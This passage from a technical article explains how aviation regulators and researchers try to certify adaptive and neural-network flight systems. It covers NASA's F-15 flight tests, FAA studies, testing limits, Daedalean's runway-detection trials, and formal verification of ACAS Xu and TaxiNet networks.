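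The project also simulated a loss of stability, but the aircraft was more stable than its aerodynamic model had predicted, which made the test milder than intended. Bosworth reported in a summary of the flights that the networks' weights had generally moved in the correct direction and that turbulence and sensor noise had not harmed the learning. The safety system disengaged the networks only after very aggressive pilot inputs. NASA then redesigned the adaptive controller to reduce the oscillations, and later flights showed a significant improvement.

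### Monitoring the learning in flight

NASA also built software called the Confidence Tool to judge whether a network's learning was reliable, and tested it on the F-15. The tool checks the network's output during flight and uses Bayesian statistics to calculate a confidence measure. A Bayesian method treats each of the network's weights as a range of plausible values. Confidence is high if these values all give nearly the same output, but if the outputs differ widely, the network has not yet settled. Jacklin says researchers first developed the statistical model for networks trained in advance, then extended it to networks that learn in flight.

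A network can still perform badly after its weights settle. The F-15's roll weights hardly changed during the formation task, even though the combined controller caused an oscillation for pilot B. A monitor that checked only whether those weights had settled could have missed the problem.

Another NASA tool measured the stability margins of the whole control system, which are the amounts by which the gain or delay could increase before control became unstable. For the X-38, a prototype spacecraft for returning crews to Earth, engineers added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands at chosen frequencies, measured the response and calculated the margins from it. The results agreed well with simulation. Jacklin suggests extending the method to adaptive controllers, which have no fixed margins because their gains keep changing.

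### Studies of how to certify adaptive controls

By 2008, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for civil use apart from gain scheduling. Jacklin, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, compared such systems with 25 items drawn from DO-178B, the software standard of the time. He judged only six to be harder for adaptive software than for conventional software: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the life-cycle data and the overall certification plan.

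He did not include traceability among the six. The FAA later took the view that machine learning breaks the links between requirements and design, but the F-15's networks were very different from one that finds a runway in an image. Engineers had chosen each input and knew what each weight did, so they could trace an oscillation to a single weight. The reference model also defined the desired response exactly. But the engineers could not specify in advance which weights the system would learn, or what would count as acceptable behaviour while it was learning.

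Jacklin expected high-fidelity simulation to provide much of the evidence, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing five values of each of three parameters takes 5³ = 125 runs, but ten parameters would take nearly 10 million. NASA's Langley Research Center therefore developed RASCLE, a tool that searches in the direction in which stability falls fastest instead of trying every combination. This finds dangerous cases sooner, though it cannot guarantee that none remain.

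Adaptive controllers also complicate redundancy. Safety-critical systems may use two differently designed programs that check each other, but two adaptive controllers can reach the same result in different ways. Their outputs may disagree until then, even when both are working properly.

Jacklin saw two ways forward: narrowing the controller's task or monitoring the controller continuously in flight. He also suggested that a system the pilot switches on, such as a conventional autopilot with a button that levels the wings, might qualify as a pilot aid, at a lower safety category. However, Rushby argued in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that pilots would never manually switch to an adaptive controller after damage, and that an automatic switch would be impossible to certify. A certified backup controller can protect an undamaged aircraft, but its safety limits may no longer be valid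 after damage, when adaptive control would be most useful.

NASA returned to the question with a study by the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) surveyed adaptive and intelligent algorithms for civil aviation and identified certification gaps for each approach. They identified the main barrier as the assumption that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

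The FAA's own study, by NASA Langley and Honeywell, explained what happens to testing when this assumption fails. An adaptive controller has infinitely many possible weight values. Testers also cannot easily say what output to expect, because it depends on what the system has already learned. Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that software assurance alone could not make such a system safe. They proposed limits on what it may learn, backed by mathematical models and formal proof, and set five safety objectives:

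- Developers show that the learning is stable and converges.
- Monitors check in flight that this remains true.
- The adaptive controller acts only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt.
- It does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution.

The objectives are sensible, but the F-15 shows how they can conflict. To meet the last one, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend ignoring small inputs to the learning process, but the same type of safeguard kept the F-15's roll network from correcting the oscillation. They also warn that it may be impossible to define safe limits and a fallback for direct adaptive control, the type used on the F-15. The safety case might then depend entirely on analysis done before the aircraft entered service.

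The study also left two basic techniques for others to invent. One would divide the possible learned states into a manageable number of groups, so that a test of one state would count for its whole group. The other would measure how much of the range of learned states the tests had covered, as structural coverage does for conventional code. The team ran out of resources before comparing its example system with every objective in the software standard, and it recommended trying the whole method on a real adaptive system. Its proposals were a plan for obtaining evidence and had not yet produced a certifiable controller.

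### The FAA's current priorities

Ten years after Jacklin's paper, *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) presented NASA's view of the certification gaps that remained. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority than learned AI. In its 2024 roadmap, it expected learning systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. It thought internationally harmonised assurance methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years.

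The FAA is concerned that a system could learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than the version the agency approved. It says systems that keep learning in use, unlike those fixed after training, may need new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

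## What data and testing can show

Engineers can test the exact version of a learned AI system that will fly. However, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates that regulators require of the most critical aircraft systems. Their argument depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, so it applies to neural networks as well as to conventional code.

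### How long a failure-free test has to last

A program contains its faults from the start, but whether one causes a failure depends on the inputs, which are unpredictable. Butler and Finelli therefore treat software failures as random events. If the software fails at a constant average rate of p per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT).

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, engineers need a test so long that software with a rate of p would pass it only 5% of the time. This gives the length of the test:

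e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

| Hazard class | Permitted rate per flight hour | Failure-free testing needed | Running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

A fleet of 100 aircraft could complete the test for a major failure in 3,000 hours each, which is expensive but possible, but would need 3,400 years for a catastrophic failure. If the software fails once during the test, the time needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If engineers then correct the fault or retrain the network, they must restart the test because the software is a new version.

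The calculation assumes that the chance of failure stays constant, that testers notice every wrong answer, and that the test conditions match those in operation. The last assumption is the hardest to meet for the runway network. Thousands of hours of approaches in sunny Florida would reveal little about how the network behaves over a snow-covered airfield in Norway.

Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from the British government's defence laboratory. He shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and argues that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. But he accepts that measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case. Based on the table, it could work for systems whose failure would have only minor effects, since a few thousand hours of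 testing is realistic.

### Extrapolation and multiple versions

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot the failure rate as it falls, and extend the line. They tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing faults had cut one program's probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. By extrapolation, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 corrections. But the last of the 23 faults would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

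The other way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. But if the failures are not independent, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

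It is also hard to establish that failures are independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million test inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A test that finds no shared failures is weak evidence of independence, because rare ones may take centuries to appear.

One attempt to fit a neural network into the existing standards still uses multiple versions. In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center and the Technical University of Munich describe a system that finds and classifies airport signs in camera images. They had earlier argued that it could meet level D. DO-178C is easiest to satisfy at that level because developers don't have to write detailed low-level requirements, which a network lacks, or measure structural coverage.

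To reach level C, they added a second, dissimilar network. Aviation standards already allow designers to meet a higher level by combining independent parts developed to a lower one. The approach applies only to networks that stop learning before they enter service, and it does not extend to levels A and B. It also depends on the two networks making different mistakes. Two networks that learned from similar photographs could misread the same rain-streaked sign, and the experiment with 27 programs is a reason not to assume that their mistakes will differ.

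### The FAA's flight tests with Daedalean

The most detailed public test of a neural network for runway landing guidance came from a joint project between the FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software. The project ran from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and its results. The FAA published the report in May 2022, according to a company announcement carried by AVweb (2022).

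The system guides a small aircraft towards a hard-surface runway in daylight and good visibility, from 2 nautical miles away to 0.3 nautical miles away. Its only external sensor is a camera that takes six pictures a second. The project's safety analysis assigned the landing guidance level C if it advised a pilot and level A if it controlled a fully autonomous aircraft.

One network finds the runway in the picture. A second takes a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around it and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's geometry. They include the position of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended, and the distance from there to the threshold, the near end of the runway. Conventional software looks up the runway's width in a database, calculates the aircraft's position from these numbers, and smooths the results over time.

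Daedalean decided against having the network output the runway's four corners because trees can hide a corner, and a small mistake in placing one can cause a large error in the calculated altitude. The second network consists of four networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. The system averages their outputs and uses the disagreement between them to help estimate its uncertainty.

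Balduzzi and colleagues used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and more than 30,000 synthetic ones. People marked the runway in every real image by hand, at about 20 seconds per image, or some 1,100 hours in total. The developers used about 85% of the images for training and held back several groups of about 2,000 to measure errors.

The table gives the errors in one of the six outputs, the distance from vanishing point to threshold, at an intermediate stage of training. The last column gives the share of errors that fell within the network's estimate of one standard deviation. This share should be about 68% if that estimate is right.

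| Images held back from training | Median error (pixels) | 95th-percentile error (pixels) | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from training approaches | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Synthetic images | 0.8 | 7.1 | 87% |
| New approaches, Buochs (Switzerland) | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno (Czech Republic) | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
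| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error on new runways was more than ten times the error on random frames. The random frames are an easy test because a training image may show the same scene a fraction of a second earlier. The network's estimates of its own error were also too low on new runways, where a pilot or a monitor would most need a warning. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network generalised well to new images of familiar runways but had memorised some aspects of those runways. They called for more data, a simpler network or more varied training images.

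The project followed the W-shaped process, which Daedalean had developed with EASA. It extends the conventional sequence of requirements, design and testing with steps for managing data, training the network and verifying the result. Under this process, developers should reserve a test set until they have chosen the final model. The project did not collect one because the system was still in design and a suitable set would have been costly. The developers instead used the images in the table, but they had also used such images to choose between versions of the network, so the measured errors may be lower than they would have been on a fresh test set.

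The flight tests took place in Florida on 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board a modified Cessna 182. The pilots flew 18 approaches over two flights, to both familiar runways and runways that were not in the training data. On the first approach, to a familiar runway, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite-navigation track most of the way.

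The network had never seen the runways at Vero Beach, but it worked well on two of four approaches to one of them. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. Its uncertainty was so high that it gave no guidance, which is the safe response. It also worked on all three approaches to another runway it had never seen, despite glare from a low sun, but slightly underestimated the distance and altitude because the database had the wrong runway width. While cruising between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

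Other failures came from the prototype's hardware or from low light. The onboard computer could run the first network only once every 1.4 seconds, so the system lost the runway during sharp turns. After sunset, the system did not detect a runway that the FAA's pilots could still see, although it was not intended for those conditions.

AVweb's summary of the project describes the performance as robust on both trained and untrained runways. The flights show that the method can work on a new runway, but they are too few to establish how often it fails. By the 3/p rule, even 18 perfect approaches would support only the claim that fewer than about one in six goes wrong.

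### Why generalisation bounds are often too loose

Learning theory offers another way to reason about images the network has not seen. A generalisation bound is a guarantee of this form, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

E_out ≤ E_in + ε

E_in is the network's average error on the developers' examples, and E_out is its average error over all the inputs it will receive. The margin ε allows for the difference between them, and δ is the chance that the developers drew an unusually easy set of examples.

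The simplest bounds on a network's failure rate use n images that played no part in training. If each answer is either right or wrong, the true failure rate exceeds the measured one by at most ε = √(ln(1/δ)/2n), with confidence 1 − δ. With 2,000 images and 95% confidence, ε is 0.027, so a network that fails on 1% of those images would have a true failure rate of no more than 3.7%, with the same confidence. This bound is useful, but ε shrinks slowly as n grows, and reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 billion images.

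Other bounds need only the training images. They must allow for the fact that training chose the weights to suit those very images, so they depend on how many different networks the training could have produced. If that number is N, a simple version is:

ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n)

Each of Daedalean's four networks has about 2.25 million weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, the number of possible networks, N, is 2 to the power of 72 million, and ln N is about 50 million. With 200,000 training images, ε is about 11. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

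Researchers have found tighter bounds, for example by using the fact that a trained network can often be compressed to a much smaller one, but these bounds are still weak. Balduzzi and colleagues cite one that guarantees just over 5% accuracy for a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The network's measured accuracy was 65%. They suggest using such bounds to compare designs and spot networks that are too complex, and relying on large amounts of fresh data for the actual guarantee.

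The bound for Daedalean's network was calculated from held-back images and assumes that the network's errors follow a normal distribution. Its margin is proportional to 1/√n, as in the first formula. However, the bound applies to the average error, and a network can be right on average while placing the runway far to the left on one approach and far to the right on the next. The measured errors also departed from a normal distribution, mainly among the large errors that matter most for safety.

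All these bounds assume that the developers drew their images independently from the conditions the aircraft will meet. But a 90-second approach produces 540 images of one runway in one kind of weather. Daedalean collected about 20,000 training images from about 40 approaches in Florida, but these are much weaker evidence about new runways than 20,000 independent samples would be. The number of airports, 14, is probably a better guide to how much the network had learned about runways in general.

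### NASA's list of the evidence a network needs

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (May 2024), NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues set out what an applicant should be able to show the FAA. The paper covers AI that developers train on labelled examples.

They ask for two properties of the network itself, generalisation and robustness. They would measure generalisation by comparing the network's performance on training and test data. Robustness means that a small change to the input should not upset the intended behaviour. Near the boundary between two classes, however, a small change should alter a classifier's answer. Tests can sample small input changes, while mathematical proof can cover every change within a small range.

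Developers would have to measure performance during training, after choosing the final network, and again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The last measurement matters because engineers may remove parts of the network or change how it runs to fit the aircraft's hardware.

The data must also have certain properties. For the runway network, the main ones would mean the following:

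- **Relevance:** the images show the kinds of runway and approach that the system is for.
- **Completeness:** they cover the full range of conditions, in combination as well as singly.
- **Representativeness:** each condition appears about as often as it does in operation.
- **Accuracy:** the marked area in each image really is the runway.

Some of these goals conflict. If only one landing in 500 takes place in snow, a representative set of 10,000 approaches would contain 20 snowy ones, which may be too few for a network to learn from. Adding more would help the network but make the set less representative. Agogino and colleagues accept this deliberate imbalance for classifiers, which might otherwise favour the common classes. But if a test set were imbalanced in this way, the developers would have to weight the results to get a realistic error rate.

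The applicant would back these claims with documents on six subjects: the system and its operating conditions, the requirements, the data, the network's performance, its architecture, and the checks on all of these. Agogino and colleagues do not say how much evidence is enough at each level of criticality, but planned to address that in a later revision. They also acknowledge that measures such as average error are hard to translate into safety objectives. An applicant could therefore supply every document and still not know whether the network was good enough for level C.

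### Measuring coverage of the operating conditions

To judge whether data are complete, engineers first need to define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For Daedalean's system, these conditions included distance to the runway, angle of descent, height of the sun and visibility. Engineers can then divide the range of each quantity into equal intervals, so that the domain becomes a grid of boxes. The coverage ratio is the share of boxes that contain at least one image.

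Balduzzi and colleagues tried this for the aircraft's position. They divided each quantity into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 boxes. About 700 contained data, a coverage of 70%. Most of the empty boxes represented flight conditions too dangerous to fly on purpose, such as a steep approach from well off to one side. The data also had gaps that were easier to fill, with too little bad weather, no desert surroundings and no runways wider than 50 metres. The researchers concluded that their data were not complete enough.

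The coverage ratio depends on how finely the engineers divide the domain. If the whole domain is one box, a single image gives 100% coverage. If they divide six quantities into ten intervals each, there are a million boxes, and 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth of them. Engineers who state a coverage figure therefore also need to describe the grid and explain why conditions within each box are similar enough for one image to represent them all. Even full coverage does not show that the images are representative, because a box with one image counts as much as a box with thousands.

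Agogino and colleagues describe a second measure, based on requirements. If engineers write a requirement in formal logic, a tool can list each condition in it and check whether the data contain an example in which that condition affects the outcome. One of Daedalean's requirements, for instance, was to identify runways in images within certain brightness limits. This measure links the data more closely to what the system must do, but it covers only the conditions written in the requirements.

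The grid has the same weakness. Nobody had listed rivers with two bridges as an operating condition, so no coverage figure would have exposed that gap. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest looking for such omissions by analysing large numbers of unlabelled images. They also blurred parts of their images to find out which parts the network relied on. Blurring the runway nearly always caused larger errors than blurring the background, which is some evidence that the network had learned to use the runway itself rather than a nearby building that other airports would lack.

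### Simulated images

Simulation can fill some of the gaps in the data. Engineers can generate approaches that would be too dangerous to fly, set the weather and the position of the sun, and record exactly where the runway is without marking it by hand. Daedalean built its synthetic images from terrain data and aerial photographs, then processed them to imitate the flaws of a real camera.

A synthetic image may look realistic to a person and still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network. In the tests above, the median error was 0.8 pixels on synthetic images and 17.3 pixels on real runways that were new to the network. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that results on synthetic images do not indicate how the finished system will perform. They measured errors on these images separately, so that good results in simulation could not hide poor ones on real photographs.

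Even altering real images can introduce errors. The developers randomly rotated training images to imitate a banking aircraft. This widened the range of conditions but made the training data less like actual landings, in which aircraft usually approach with their wings level. On wings-level images, the network developed a slight bias in the vertical position of the vanishing point.

Simulation also cannot remove the limit that Butler and Finelli found. A large computer cluster could run 300,000 hours of simulated approaches in a reasonable time, but those hours would support a claim about real flights only if difficult conditions were as frequent in the simulator as in operation. Engineers would have to use real flights to establish how often those conditions occur, and for the rarest ones that would again take more flying than they can do.

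## Mathematical proof about neural networks

A test shows only how a neural network responds to one input. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Researchers can produce such proofs for small neural networks. Much of their work on aircraft concerns collision avoidance, for which engineers can state precise requirements.

### Splitting a network into cases

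Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs zero if its input is negative, and otherwise passes the input on unchanged:

ReLU(v) = max(0, v)

Each unit is therefore either off or on. Once every unit's state is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily.

A network with two units shows how this leads to a proof:

a = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − 1)

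y = a − b

Suppose engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 3. The method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. Since x is at most 3, a lies between 0 and 3. Since x − 1 is at most 2, b lies between 0 and 2. These ranges give an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3 for a − b. This bound is correct but too weak, because it combines the largest a with the smallest b. But a is 3 only when x is 3, and b is 2 at that point.

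Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

| State of a | State of b | Values of x | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 | 1 |
| Off | On | None, because x would have to be below 0 and above 1 | – | – |

These four cases cover every value of x in the range, so y can never exceed 1. In practice, a program called a solver looks for a counterexample, which here would be an x that makes y greater than 1. If every case leads to a contradiction, the property holds. If the solver finds a counterexample, engineers can run the network on it to confirm the failure.

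Proof is difficult because each additional unit doubles the number of cases. Twenty units give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly for every network.

The solver, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of the cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate numbers, temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function, and corrects them during the search. It splits a unit into its two cases only after correcting that unit five times.

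Reluplex also uses ranges to settle units without splitting them. In the example, if the solver has already limited x to values below 0.5, then x − 1 must be negative and b must be off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units settled all the others.

### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The FAA leads development of the family of systems it belongs to. ACAS Xu can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

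ACAS Xu originally chose its advice from a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the table contains a score for each of the five advisories in 120 million situations. Seven quantities define a situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
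- the speed of the aircraft
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The table has 600 million numbers and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers cut it down from a version 180 times larger. Modern computers can hold that much, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted something that would run on existing equipment, and considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough.

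In work sponsored by the FAA, researchers trained a network to reproduce the table's scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer. They therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one has to run in any given situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

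The first set of 45 networks was less safe than the table in simulation, with 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues traced part of the problem to sudden jumps in the table's scores, which a smooth function reproduces badly. After they changed the training, the networks' rate fell to 1.45. The final networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%. These figures come from 10 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a dangerous answer in an encounter that was not simulated.

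### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on an early version of the 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The table gives seven of them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
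| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is either the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

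The remaining three properties each concerned one network, and Reluplex proved all three. The proofs for the 41 networks in the first row took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits in total. That is a lot of computation for networks of this size, but the number of splits is a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible cases for each network.

A network can fail a property without being faulty. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the property itself was wrong. The failure in the last row was a real error, in which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's, and they planned to correct it by retraining.

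They also tested local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input if changing each number in that input by up to δ never changes the advice. Proofs take much longer as δ increases. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and 4 hours with δ = 0.1.

The FAA's role in Reluplex is less clear than its role in the compression work. Katz and colleagues say a grant from Intel partly funded their work. They do not mention an FAA grant, but they thank Neal Suchy of the FAA for his comments and support.

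### Checking the table itself

Recent work suggests that ACAS Xu may not need neural networks. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, store the advice as a chain of yes-or-no questions and merge identical parts of the chain. This method reproduces the tables' advice exactly and reduces five tables of 944 megabytes each to about 12 megabytes in total, well within the limit that led Julian and colleagues to use networks. However, it stores only the best advisory and not the scores, which ACAS Xu has to combine when there are several intruders, so it cannot yet handle those encounters.

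Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the early networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in at least 92% of the situations where no turn was needed, but in only 57% to 70% of the situations where a turn was needed. Julian and colleagues had reported agreement of 90% to 94% on turning advice for their single large network. Part of the gap may arise because Boniol and colleagues used different tables, with several times as many situations. Still, average agreement over all situations can be high even when agreement is poor in the situations that matter most for safety.

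They then checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables and found that four fail for at least one table. The property about the score limit is difficult to compare because their method does not keep the scores. Katz and colleagues had also checked some of the properties on only one network. Even so, engineers who find that a network has a property that the table lacks must decide whether the property or the table is wrong, which a solver cannot determine.

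### Analysing the network and the aircraft together

Each Reluplex property concerns a single output from a network. Proving these properties does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because the network gives new advice every second as both aircraft move. Closed-loop verification covers the whole sequence, including how the aircraft responds to each piece of advice.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the early networks, with part of their funding from the research offices of the US Air Force and Navy. They made several assumptions in the system's favour:

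- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line.

They counted the outcome as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

Their method works backwards from these unsafe positions. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings, which divided the unsafe situations into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It runs the networks on those earlier situations to check whether they would have given the advice that led to the collision. It repeats the process until no earlier situation is possible or the aircraft are so far apart that the system would not yet have been active. In the second case, the program has found a complete path from a safe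 start to a collision.

The program usually found such a path within a minute. Rounding can create false alarms, so Bak and Tran replayed the paths with the original networks and no rounding. The aircraft still collided. In one example, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of an intruder that was overtaking it, but the networks turned it back into the intruder's path.

Random simulation was much less effective at finding these failures. When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions. When their vertical separation was changing, there was only about one collision in every 21 million encounters. The simulations also missed the more unusual cases. With changing vertical separation, the fastest aircraft to collide in 150 million simulations was flying at 343 feet per second, while Bak and Tran's method found a collision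 at 964 feet per second.

The safety proof covers aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 590 to 710 knots. That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof covers little of the flying a drone would do. It also applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs before running the networks. The collisions occurred with an early prototype and do not show that the ACAS Xu tables or later networks have the same faults.

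Other closed-loop studies have had better results. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers the five of the 45 networks that are for aircraft at the same altitude. It reports that the aircraft stayed safe in every scenario tried. This is compatible with Bak and Tran's finding, because a chosen set of scenarios can miss the dangerous ones.

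Irfan, Julian and colleagues studied networks for a related small-drone system in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. The networks were not locally robust everywhere, but the analysis showed that a drone following their advice would avoid a collision, given certain assumptions about how it flies. A brief wrong answer may do no harm if the network corrects it a second later. Local robustness is therefore not enough to guarantee safety, and it is not always necessary.

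### A network that had already flown

Engineers at Collins Aerospace used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. This network had no table to copy, and its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. The network had already controlled an aircraft in a flight test against a second aircraft, with a backup planner available.

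*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that, as expected, the network always turns away from the intruder when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. Contrary to expectations, it sometimes fails to turn away when an incoming intruder is exactly at the minimum permitted distance.

The aircraft were supposed to stay at least 2,000 metres apart. The engineers examined the moment when the distance was exactly 2,000 metres, rather than whole flights, and worked out which turns would bring the aircraft closer together. They left out situations where no permitted turn could help, so the network could have avoided every failure they found. They found failures for every intruder direction they sampled.

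They also described six simple encounters, such as a head-on approach, and stated what the network should do in each. The network did what they expected in only one. In another test, a change of 0.02 in the scaled inputs switched the network's output from a strong left turn to a right turn.

The likely cause was that the simulator had rarely put the network in these situations during training. Counterexamples identify the missing situations exactly, so engineers can add them to the next round of training. The retrained network needs a new proof, since correcting one answer may change others.

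### TaxiNet and the problem of images

Boeing's TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer.

The safety requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway is simple, but specifying which images the network has to handle is much harder. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels consists of 216,000 numbers, and most combinations of those numbers are visual noise that no camera would record. A solver that checked all of them would find failures on images that never occur, so engineers need a mathematical description of the images that do occur.

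In 2021, Sydney Katz and other researchers at Stanford University used a second neural network as that description. They trained a generative model, which produces new images similar to its training examples, on simulated views of a runway. The model produces a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that account for other differences between images.

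The researchers then connected the generative model to a small version of TaxiNet designed for images of that size. The combined network takes the four numbers and outputs the two estimates, so it has four inputs instead of 128. This made it small enough for the kind of closed-loop analysis used in collision avoidance. For each small range of positions and headings, the researchers calculated every steering command the network could give and where the aircraft could go next. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards the centreline.

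The proof covers only the images that the generative model can produce. If a shadow, a wet patch or worn paint makes a real image look different from all of these, the guarantee does not apply. The researchers measured how well the generative model reproduced a sample of simulator images, but that measurement has the usual limits of testing. The proof also depends on their model of how the aircraft moves, and it does not cover the full-size TaxiNet or photographs from a real camera. Engineers have separately built a run-time monitor to check TaxiNet during operation.

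### Why a runway detector is harder still

TaxiNet's task suits this method because two numbers, position and heading, largely determine the camera image. Applying the method to a network that has to find any runway from the air would require a generative model of all runways, surroundings, weather and light. Nobody can check that such a model is complete, because a runway can't be defined in pixel values.

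Engineers can avoid needing a definition by proving local robustness around real photographs. For example, they might prove that changing the brightness of every pixel in a photograph by up to 1% moves the estimated runway corners by no more than two pixels. This would cover more variations of the photograph than any test could. But snow changes many pixels by far more than 1%, and a proof about one photograph does not cover photographs of other airports.

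The other obstacle is the size of the networks. Each of Daedalean's runway networks has about 2.25 million weights, while each of the early ACAS Xu networks has only 300 ReLUs. Solvers have improved greatly since Reluplex. Since 2022, the annual competition for verification tools has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. However, the competition requires proof only that small changes to particular images leave the classification the same. A tool may prove this for a very large network and still fail on a much smaller one if the property covers a wide range of inputs.

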